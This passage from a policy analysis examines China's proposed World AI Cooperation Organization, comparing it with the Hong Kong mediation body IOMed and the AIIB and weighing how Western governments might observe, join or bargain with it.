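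Four of the 19 negotiating states, Thailand, Sri Lanka, Madagascar and Côte d'Ivoire, are not among the signatories listed in IOMed's *Basic Documents*. Negotiating required little of them and did not commit them to joining.

### Eight members choose the leadership

Thirty-three states signed the convention in Hong Kong on 30 May 2025. It needed three ratifications to enter into force, as WAICO's agreement does, and did so on 29 August. When the governing council first met on 20 October, only eight states had ratified it. The other signatories could observe but not vote.

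The eight were probably China, Nicaragua, Venezuela, Congo, Kiribati, Pakistan, Kenya and Dominica, the first eight on IOMed's list of parties. The council elected China's representative, Hua Chunying, as its chair, with vice-chairs from Venezuela and Kenya. It appointed Teresa Cheng as secretary-general and Sun Jin as her deputy.

Magliveras worried that a handful of early members would make WAICO's first decisions, and this happened at IOMed. Nothing suggests that anyone objected to the candidates or that the council held a vote. Still, 37 states had signed by then, so fewer than a quarter of them chose the people who would run the organization. The secretary-general serves five years and can be reappointed once. States that ratified a few months later can influence the budget, but not the choice of secretary-general until 2030, unless Cheng leaves early.

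Cheng is well qualified. She has been president of the London-based Chartered Institute of Arbitrators and a member of the World Bank's sanctions board. She was Hong Kong's justice secretary from 2018 to 2022, during the 2019 protests and the introduction of the national security law. The United States imposed sanctions on her in 2020. Western companies might therefore hesitate to bring a case to her organization, even if its mediators are fair.

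Sun's appointment bears more directly on agenda-setting. He ran the preparatory office and chaired the negotiations, and he now helps run the permanent staff. The staff prepare the annual budget and report, which the council then approves. He has contributed to most of the organization's papers since 2023 and probably knows them better than any member's delegation does.

### Growth without the West

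By October 2026, IOMed had grown to 48 signatory or acceding states, 18 of which had ratified or acceded, according to Xinhua's *IOMed eyes inclusive global mediation ecosystem* (2026). The Standard's *IOMed achieves growth in membership and successful mediation cases* soon afterward reported that 19 had done so. No G7 or EU country is among them.

Of the 37 WAICO signatories that can be identified by name, 25 have also signed the mediation convention. The other 12 are Brazil, Brunei, Georgia, Lesotho, Malaysia, Oman, Russia, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania, Vietnam and Zambia. Several of these governments are larger and more independent than China's usual partners, so they give WAICO's council more members who could stand up to China.

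Outsiders have used IOMed without joining it. It settled a shipping dispute between Chinese and Singaporean parties after a single day of mediation, Xinhua reports, although Singapore is not a member. It planned a cooperation agreement with UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organization in Rome that works on private law. The Standard also reported that the secretary of the UN's trade law commission would speak at IOMed's first forum in December 2026. Such links lend IOMed prestige, roughly as distinguished guests did for Wuzhen, though the parties to a mediation also get their dispute settled.

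China also benefits from hosting the organization. At the signing, Hong Kong's justice secretary, Paul Lam, wrote that hostile forces were trying to "de-internationalise" the city, according to TRT World's *China establishes new global mediation body in Hong Kong*. A global headquarters helps the city show that it is still international. People's Daily's *HK's potential as global mediation capital highlighted* reports that China's Foreign Ministry has promised continued financial support for developing countries that take disputes to the organization. The money pays for a service the parties want, but it also makes part of the caseload depend on China's budget.

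### What carries over to an AI organization

Formal control at the AIIB comes from capital. China has a veto there because it bought 30 per cent of the shares. At WAICO each state has one vote, so China could not block anything by itself. That rule would also reduce Western governments' voting power. At the bank, 17 European countries together come close to a veto because of their shareholdings, while at WAICO they would have 17 of 55 votes if all the current founders ratified.

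The bank is also subject to outside checks that a policy organization lacks. It needs its triple-A rating to borrow cheaply, it finances some projects with partners, and anyone can inspect a bridge it has funded. WAICO would mostly produce standards, training courses and statements, and no rating agency would downgrade it for a standard that favours one country's suppliers.

IOMed has a different protection. It can mediate a dispute only if every party agrees, and any party can leave at any time. Venezuela, Myanmar and Cuba have each excluded territorial disputes from the start. WAICO members have no equivalent protection against a council statement they dislike. They can vote no or complain, but the statement will still carry the organization's name.

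Some wording from the two earlier agreements reappears in WAICO's. IOMed's council may vote only if consensus fails "after every effort has been exhausted", and WAICO's agreement has the same phrase. The AIIB may not accept money that would "prejudice, limit, deflect or otherwise alter" its purpose, and WAICO puts almost the same condition on donations. The overlap suggests that China's treaty drafters work from a common stock of clauses, though it does not prove that the same lawyers wrote all three agreements, since older organizations use similar language. Both earlier bodies require staff to answer to the organization alone, so WAICO's agreement or staff regulations may well do the same.

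IOMed and WAICO differ most in how they were prepared. IOMed's founders held five sessions in twenty months and had a draft for most of them, and the office published a good deal about the process. WAICO went from proposal to signature in less than a year, and there is no public record of comparable sessions.

Its choice of leader will be easier to observe. The AIIB's two presidents, IOMed's secretary-general and the head of the World Internet Conference's secretariat had all held senior public office in mainland China or Hong Kong. A Brazilian or Kenyan in charge in Shanghai would break this pattern. Governments that want a leader from elsewhere have to ratify before the council chooses, because IOMed signatories still waiting for their parliaments to approve the treaty had no say in the choice.

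## Ways of taking part, and what each gives the host

A government that wants a say in who runs WAICO has to ratify the treaty early, which is close to the largest commitment Beijing asks for. Most foreigners who deal with Shanghai commit to much less. The steps below are ordered by size of commitment, smallest first.

| Step | Tests it touches | What the participant gains | Getting out |
|---|---|---|---|
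| Speaking as an individual | Framing, slightly | An audience, contacts, a sense of official thinking | Decline the next invitation, though old quotations stay in circulation |
| Sending an official delegation | Framing and membership, since the host counts delegations | Private talks with officials | Send someone junior next year, or nobody |
| Endorsing an outcome document | Framing | Goodwill, and better wording if the host negotiates | Disown the text in public |
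| Observing at WAICO | Membership | Early knowledge of plans | Stop attending |
| Joining WAICO alone | All three | One council vote and the right to make proposals | A year's notice, with dues still owing |
| Joining as a group | All three | Possibly enough votes to block a motion | The same notice for each state, and each departure weakens the rest |

### Speaking as an individual

Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology policy, attended the 2026 conference and described it in a short comment in DigiChina's *Forum*. Officials and academics used careful language on the main stage. The smaller sessions she attended discussed practical questions, such as whether an AI agent should have legal status, whether a humanoid robot should have a lifelong identity number, and what standards would let agents from different countries work together. A foreign lawyer or engineer in such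 a session may learn which options Chinese regulators are considering before they decide.

In exchange, the host gets quotations. CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a "Circle of Friends"?* (2026) introduces its interviews as "widespread praise" for WAICO. Armin Grunwald, whose office advises the German parliament on technology, spoke of a "huge opportunity" to return to a more cooperative approach, but the sentence quoted does not mention WAICO. Radwan, of the UN Environment Programme, came closer to praise this time, saying "We very much hope to be invited to participate". CCTV Finance's *"China's Proposal" Opens a New Chapter in Global AI Development and Governance* (2026) similarly presents an interview with Nicholas Dirks, the head of the New York Academy of Sciences. Dirks also co-chairs the international advisory board of a centre at Fudan University, so he has closer ties to the hosts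 than a visiting speaker would have.

In these cases, a speaker's job title matters more than what they say. When Arnaud Taddei discussed security standards at Wuzhen in November, China Economic Net's *European Experts Look to China for Stronger Cooperation on AI Governance* (2026) identified him as the chair of an ITU study group and, in its headline, counted him among the "European Experts". Speakers who want to appear in a personal capacity should say so in their slides and ask the organisers to leave their employer off the programme.

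Scientists may also be able to influence Beijing without attending its forums. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, argues in the DigiChina collection that China's leaders have more reason to talk about safety now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, because they want to look credible to people such as the 200 or so researchers and former heads of state who signed a 2025 petition to the UN calling for AI "red lines". Signing it didn't require a trip to Shanghai. But scientists need to talk to Chinese officials to find out whether those who agree about "safety" are thinking of censorship.

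### Delegations and endorsements

An official delegation gives the host another participant to count, and sometimes publicity as well. Wang Binying, a deputy head of the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, spoke at the 2025 High-Level Meeting. WIPO's own account, *Global Solidarity in the AI Era*, repeats Premier Li Qiang's message that China is ready to contribute "Chinese solutions and wisdom". A press office can avoid this by reporting what its own delegate said and leaving out the host's speech.

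Governments can also vary the rank of their representatives, as Washington and the European Commission did at Wuzhen, but junior diplomats rarely meet anyone who can change a text.

Endorsing a document is harder to undo than attending, because no procedure exists for taking an endorsement back. It can still be worthwhile if every party had to agree to the wording. The leaders of APEC, which works by consensus, met in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Xinhua's *APEC Shenzhen meeting new peak in Asia-Pacific economic cooperation* (2026), they issued a "Shenzhen Outlook", and the meeting endorsed a statement on using digital and emerging technologies for "jobs and prosperity". Afterwards Foreign Minister Wang Yi praised China's contribution to getting the statement endorsed and said the journey toward Xi's "Asia-Pacific community" had begun. The host can still describe a negotiated text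 in its own terms, but the other governments can point to the wording they approved.

### Observing

Observer status suits a government that wants to follow WAICO's work without taking responsibility for it. Bangladesh has chosen it, and Graylin recommends it as one of the less demanding alternatives to ignoring the organization. He suggested watching whether any member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, would apply for observer status.

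The council's rules of procedure will probably determine what observers may read or say. Before accepting observer status, a government could ask Beijing for written assurances that it will receive drafts when members do and can have an objection recorded. Without them, it would mostly be lending its name. Observers also have no power over the most important decisions. At the mediation organization in Hong Kong, some signatories could only watch as eight other states chose the leaders.

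### Legitimacy against influence

Michael Caster, who runs the China programme at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, argues against joining in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a round-up by CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia. He thinks WAICO can matter without replacing any existing body, because it can convene governments, train officials and coordinate research until China's approach seems normal. Its members can then promote that approach in forums that carry more weight. He singles out Serbia, "a European state lending early legitimacy" to the project, and wants Europe to watch who follows. He admits that, for now, China's bid for leadership is more aspirational than effective.

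Graylin agrees with much of this but recommends "engagement rather than boycott". He thinks Beijing intends WAICO to rival the UN, but that its programmes complement the UN's work. Those programmes do much the same work as Guterres's proposed Global Fund for AI would. If Western governments ignored WAICO, they would leave that work to China just as the UN was making it a priority.

Sceptics answer, in Graylin's summary, that Beijing gives up little by engaging and gains multilateral cover for Chinese standards. He replies that an arrangement can be worth having even if the other side gives up little, provided that it improves on the present and lets outsiders check something they could not check before. That is a useful test. A training programme that published its syllabus and let outsiders sit in would pass it, while a seat at a council session that published nothing would not.

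Graylin's and Caster's positions are closer than they look. Besides observer status, Graylin proposes technical work on evaluating AI systems and links between WAICO's programmes and the UN fund. None of these requires membership, and the last two could go ahead without a visible Western presence in the council chamber. The argument that only insiders can amend a text is much stronger for full members than for observers, because full members can at least withhold agreement while the council looks for consensus.

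Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, expects Chinese norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. On the evidence so far, she thinks WAICO mostly brings together projects that China already runs with individual countries. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* similarly argues that the organization does not need authority to shape how the world uses AI.

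If they are right, a Western seat on the council would do little to help Beijing or to win back influence from it. A European government worried about Kenya's choices could do more by paying for computing power in Nairobi. China's offer also has weaknesses. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's diplomacy depends on the appeal of cheap Chinese models that anyone can download, and that reported plans to restrict such downloads abroad would reduce that appeal. But the laboratory leaders Graylin met said they had felt no government pressure to close their models. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also wrote for CEIAS, points out that companies earn little from models they give away and may run short of money to keep up.

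Blablová also makes a case for taking part that is unrelated to influence. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their safety rules) than comparable Western ones. If WAICO got its members to demand better testing, people far outside it would benefit. Western institutes know a lot about such testing and could share their expertise without joining.

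### Washington and Brussels

The American position is the most hostile. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, quotes a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that signed the American statement on AI opportunities. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft reads, and a place in Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives". An unnamed US official said the aim was to tell partners that "you can't have it both ways". China's embassy in Washington replied that such actions would stifle AI advances and serve no one's interests.

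Reuters could not establish whether or when Washington would send the letter in that form. The quoted wording concerns membership, so a government might argue that observing does not count, though the official's remarks suggest that Washington would not be sympathetic. Ambassador Xie Feng, by contrast, said in inviting the United States that the two countries can compete and cooperate at once, UA.News reports.

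The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* contrasts Washington's draft warning with WAICO's growth from 29 to 38 signatories within a month. This is weak evidence that governments defied the warning. At least eight of the nine new signatories had signed before Reuters reported the draft in August, and the total was still 38 in November. The warning may have put other governments off, or Beijing may have signed up its keenest partners first.

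The EU's position is less clear. In October, according to the Cypriot newspaper Philenews, the news site Rapporteur reported that Beijing had offered the European Commission a place in WAICO and that the Commission had told national experts about the offer that week. Interfax reported that on 23 October a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, denied that the Commission had received any official invitation. Both accounts could be true if Beijing made the offer informally.

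Regnier added that the EU already works on AI risks with like-minded partners in the UN, the G7, the G20 and the OECD, that it had recently joined Pax Silica, and that Europe has its own rules. Of these bodies, the UN is the only one where most of WAICO's founders have seats of their own. For example, an EU official would not meet Lesotho's telecommunications ministry at the G7 to discuss AI standards.

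Britain has stayed out along with the rest of the G7, and this time no ally has broken ranks.

### Joining early or late

A latecomer has to accept a treaty that others wrote, and perhaps a head of staff whom others chose. Its vote may also be worth less. According to the Chatham House comment, a Chinese official said privately that Beijing planned to expand WAICO vastly, mostly with developing countries. Twenty newcomers would be enough to block 38 united founders, but every two additional members friendly to Beijing would raise the number needed by one. With 62 friendly members, the 27 EU states, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan could all vote no and still lose, because 62 votes out of 93 is exactly the two-thirds required.

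But a government that waited until 2028, say, would learn who runs the secretariat, who pays for it, what the first work programme contains and whether Washington punished Kazakhstan. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, a research firm, writes in the DigiChina collection that China's past attempts to set up technology governance bodies have not been particularly successful. She thinks this offer is more attractive than most but wants to see a broader range of countries sign before she believes it is gaining traction.

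A Western state that joined alone now could argue over the first rules but would have one vote in 39. Without joining, it could give a draft of the staff regulations to friendly founders such as Brazil or Indonesia. It would therefore lose little by waiting, unless other Western governments would have joined with it.

Caster's point about legitimacy is also an argument for joining early, since it implies that Beijing would value the first EU or G7 member far more than the fifth. A government has the most bargaining power before it joins, and the first to join can use that power for its own benefit, while the next would get less. Each government therefore has a reason to break from a common position, and China could encourage this with a deadline, as it did with the AIIB in 2015.

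### Joining as a group

The EU might not be able to join WAICO as one body because, according to Magliveras, the agreement opens membership to states, and the EU is not one. Even if the members made an exception, a single EU seat would presumably carry one vote. Getting 27 votes would require 27 governments to ratify the agreement, most of them through parliaments that work at different speeds.

EU members can join an agreement together, as the then 15 members and the European Community did when they deposited their ratifications of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change on 31 May 2002. That was possible because they all supported the treaty, whereas EU governments disagree about China. The EU took a looser approach to Pax Silica. The Commission signed for the whole Union, and Philenews reports that the State Department also lists six member states, including Germany and Italy, as signatories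 in their own right.

Governments that wanted to bargain as a group would have to agree on their conditions before any of them applied. The most useful would be a rule that staff take no instructions from governments, a published list of donors, and a first head of staff chosen after the group's ratifications take effect. Each government would also have to promise not to apply alone if Beijing refused the conditions. The Europeans made no such pact over the AIIB and still got an acceptable charter, but a group dealing with WAICO could rely less on Beijing's self-interest because WAICO has no investors to satisfy.

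### Safeguards over texts

The simplest protection is to see a draft early enough to change it. The mediation organization's preparatory office sent its draft out nine weeks before the session that discussed it, and delegations changed several clauses. At Wuzhen in 2014, delegates had nine hours overnight to review the draft. When accepting an invitation to Shanghai, a delegation could ask to receive any outcome document a month ahead and state that its silence does not mean consent. Early review worked for the mediation convention because every decision needed consensus, but a host writing a chair's statement can ignore the comments.

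Guests can also refuse joint authorship, as they did to stop the 2014 declaration. But a host can still write "we" in its own text, as it did in 2026, so a guest writing to the host should ask for more than the removal of a name. The letter could read: "Our attendance does not imply agreement with any document issued at or after the conference. Please describe such documents as statements of the host." The host may not comply, but the guest can publish the letter the same day.

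A separate statement does not need the host's permission. The best example so far is the one that Hinton, Andrew Yao and other scientists issued in Shanghai in 2025, because its Chinese signatories made it hard for Beijing to dismiss as a Western complaint. The official text a year later did not include its call for verifiable red lines. Anyone who publishes such a statement should have a Chinese translation ready. The official Chinese version of Jimmy Wales's remarks in 2015 would have been easier to correct if his own translation had already been online.

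### Safeguards over chairs, venues and money

A co-chair is useful only if the meeting cannot issue anything without both chairs. China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, co-chaired such a meeting in Brussels on 29 June 2026, according to MOFCOM's *Minister Wang Wentao and European Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič Co-Chair the First Meeting* (2026). They issued a joint statement, set up a monitoring mechanism and agreed on four subjects: the balance of trade and investment, export controls, intellectual property, and reform of the World Trade Organization. Either side could raise its complaints under these subjects. Chehadé was also a co-chair at Wuzhen, but he had no joint document to sign.

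Rotating the venue limits how long any host can use its advantage. APEC moves every year, and 2026 was China's third turn, after 2001 and 2014, according to Xinhua's *China willing to work with parties for fruitful APEC Economic Leaders' Meeting* (2026). China chose the theme and three priorities and hosted more than 300 meetings and events before the chair passed to another member. WAICO's headquarters will not move, but its members could propose holding the council's annual session in a different country each time, with that country supplying the chair. The founders of the AIIB did something similar during their negotiations.

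Members could see how the secretariat works from the inside by seconding staff to it, which means lending officials while continuing to pay them. The UN accepted many such officials in the 1990s, but developing countries complained that rich ones were in effect buying posts, and in 1997 the General Assembly decided to phase the practice out. A similar problem could arise in Shanghai, where the host could lend more people than any other member, so a limit of, say, two per country would be essential. The most valuable post to fill would be that of the clerk who records which proposals came in and what happened to them.

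The last safeguard is a cap on how much any one donor can give. The UN limits each member's share of its regular budget to 22 per cent, but that limit does not cover voluntary gifts, which are where WAICO has a gap. If an organization has 10 million dollars in dues and one would-be donor, capping each gift at a quarter of total income would limit that donor to about 3.3 million. The cap has to apply to all donors from one country together. Otherwise, three companies from the same city could each give 5 million, a fifth of the resulting 25 million, and together supply 60 per cent of the money.

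### Talks outside either side's institution

Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue on AI in late September 2026, which the Business Times essay describes as a pragmatic attempt to put guardrails around their technology war. Neither government had to join the other's organization. The dialogue has no permanent secretariat, so each side's officials write their own papers, and each side can use its own name for it. The American side calls it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while China's statement refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

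Graylin heard a proposal in Shanghai that would suit such a channel. Its supporters argued that countries can keep their own laws if they agree on how their systems connect, by using shared terms for AI incidents, a common form for reporting them, and thresholds for deciding which are urgent. The model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other, though they remained adversaries.

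Even a list of definitions frames the problem. If the United States agreed to a definition of "incident" that included an AI system criticizing a government, it would be accepting a Chinese view of safety. A list limited to criminal and terrorist misuse, which Graylin considers a more promising subject, would avoid most of this difficulty. He also thinks Washington lacks the officials to run such an arrangement and the domestic political support to sustain it.

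For everyone else, the dialogue is no substitute for a seat somewhere. Germany and Kenya cannot put an item on its agenda.
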